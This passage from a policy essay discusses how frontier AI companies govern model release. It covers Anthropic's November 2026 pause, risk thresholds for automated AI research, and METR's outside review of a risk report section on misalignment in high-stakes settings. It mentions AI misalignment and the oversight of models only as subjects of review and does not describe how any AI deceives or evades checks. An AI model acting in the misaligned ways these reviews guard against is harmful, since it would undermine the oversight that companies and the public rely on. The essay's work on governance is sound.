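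Anthropic has since used its discretion to be cautious. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the decision, presents the pause as one of several voluntary steps. The policy allowed the pause but did not require it, which is good evidence that a flexible policy does not always lead to the convenient decision. But the same flexibility lets the company resume releases when it likes.

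Meeting a threshold does not always trigger a fixed response. In the same month, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research but was still "evaluating the implications", according to the filing quoted by Zinner. Its policy lists plans for that point, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work, but does not require them to be in place before work continues.

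The best trigger depends on the decision. A company can safely set a fixed score that starts deeper testing and basic safeguards, because a false alarm at that stage does fairly little harm. An expiry date would force the company to renew the score before it becomes outdated. A pause is too disruptive to depend on one score, so it needs a written case. The company should be free to add protections at any time, but should have to publish its reasons before removing them or raising a threshold.

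The Frontier Model Forum reports that most leading developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. Some also preregister their tests, writing down the questions, scoring and analysis before running them. These practices help, but both teams work for a company that benefits from releasing the model, so someone outside it should check the reasoning too.

### What outside review adds

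METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show that what reviewers can find depends on their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but have little chance of finding evidence that the company left out.

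METR had much more private data when it reviewed the section on automated research. This let it tell the public that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether they mattered to the findings. The question remained unsettled, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The review was still useful because it showed how close the decision was.

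The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Anthropic's policy aims for reviews within 30 days of the reviewers receiving a report, but does not require releases to wait for them. To protect reviewers' independence, the policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company and requires the oversight trust to approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic's plans for the automated research threshold also include outside review, so its November finding should make such reviews more regular.

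Other companies promise less. Google may involve outsiders where appropriate, but according to the GovAI analysis, Google does not specify when, or what information they would get. At Microsoft, internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside experts.

Slow reviews are least harmful when a company wants to loosen its precautions. If Google had to get outside agreement before raising an alert threshold, or Anthropic before removing a safeguard, the existing protection would stay in place during the review. A late answer would delay the company and cost it money, but would not leave the public exposed.
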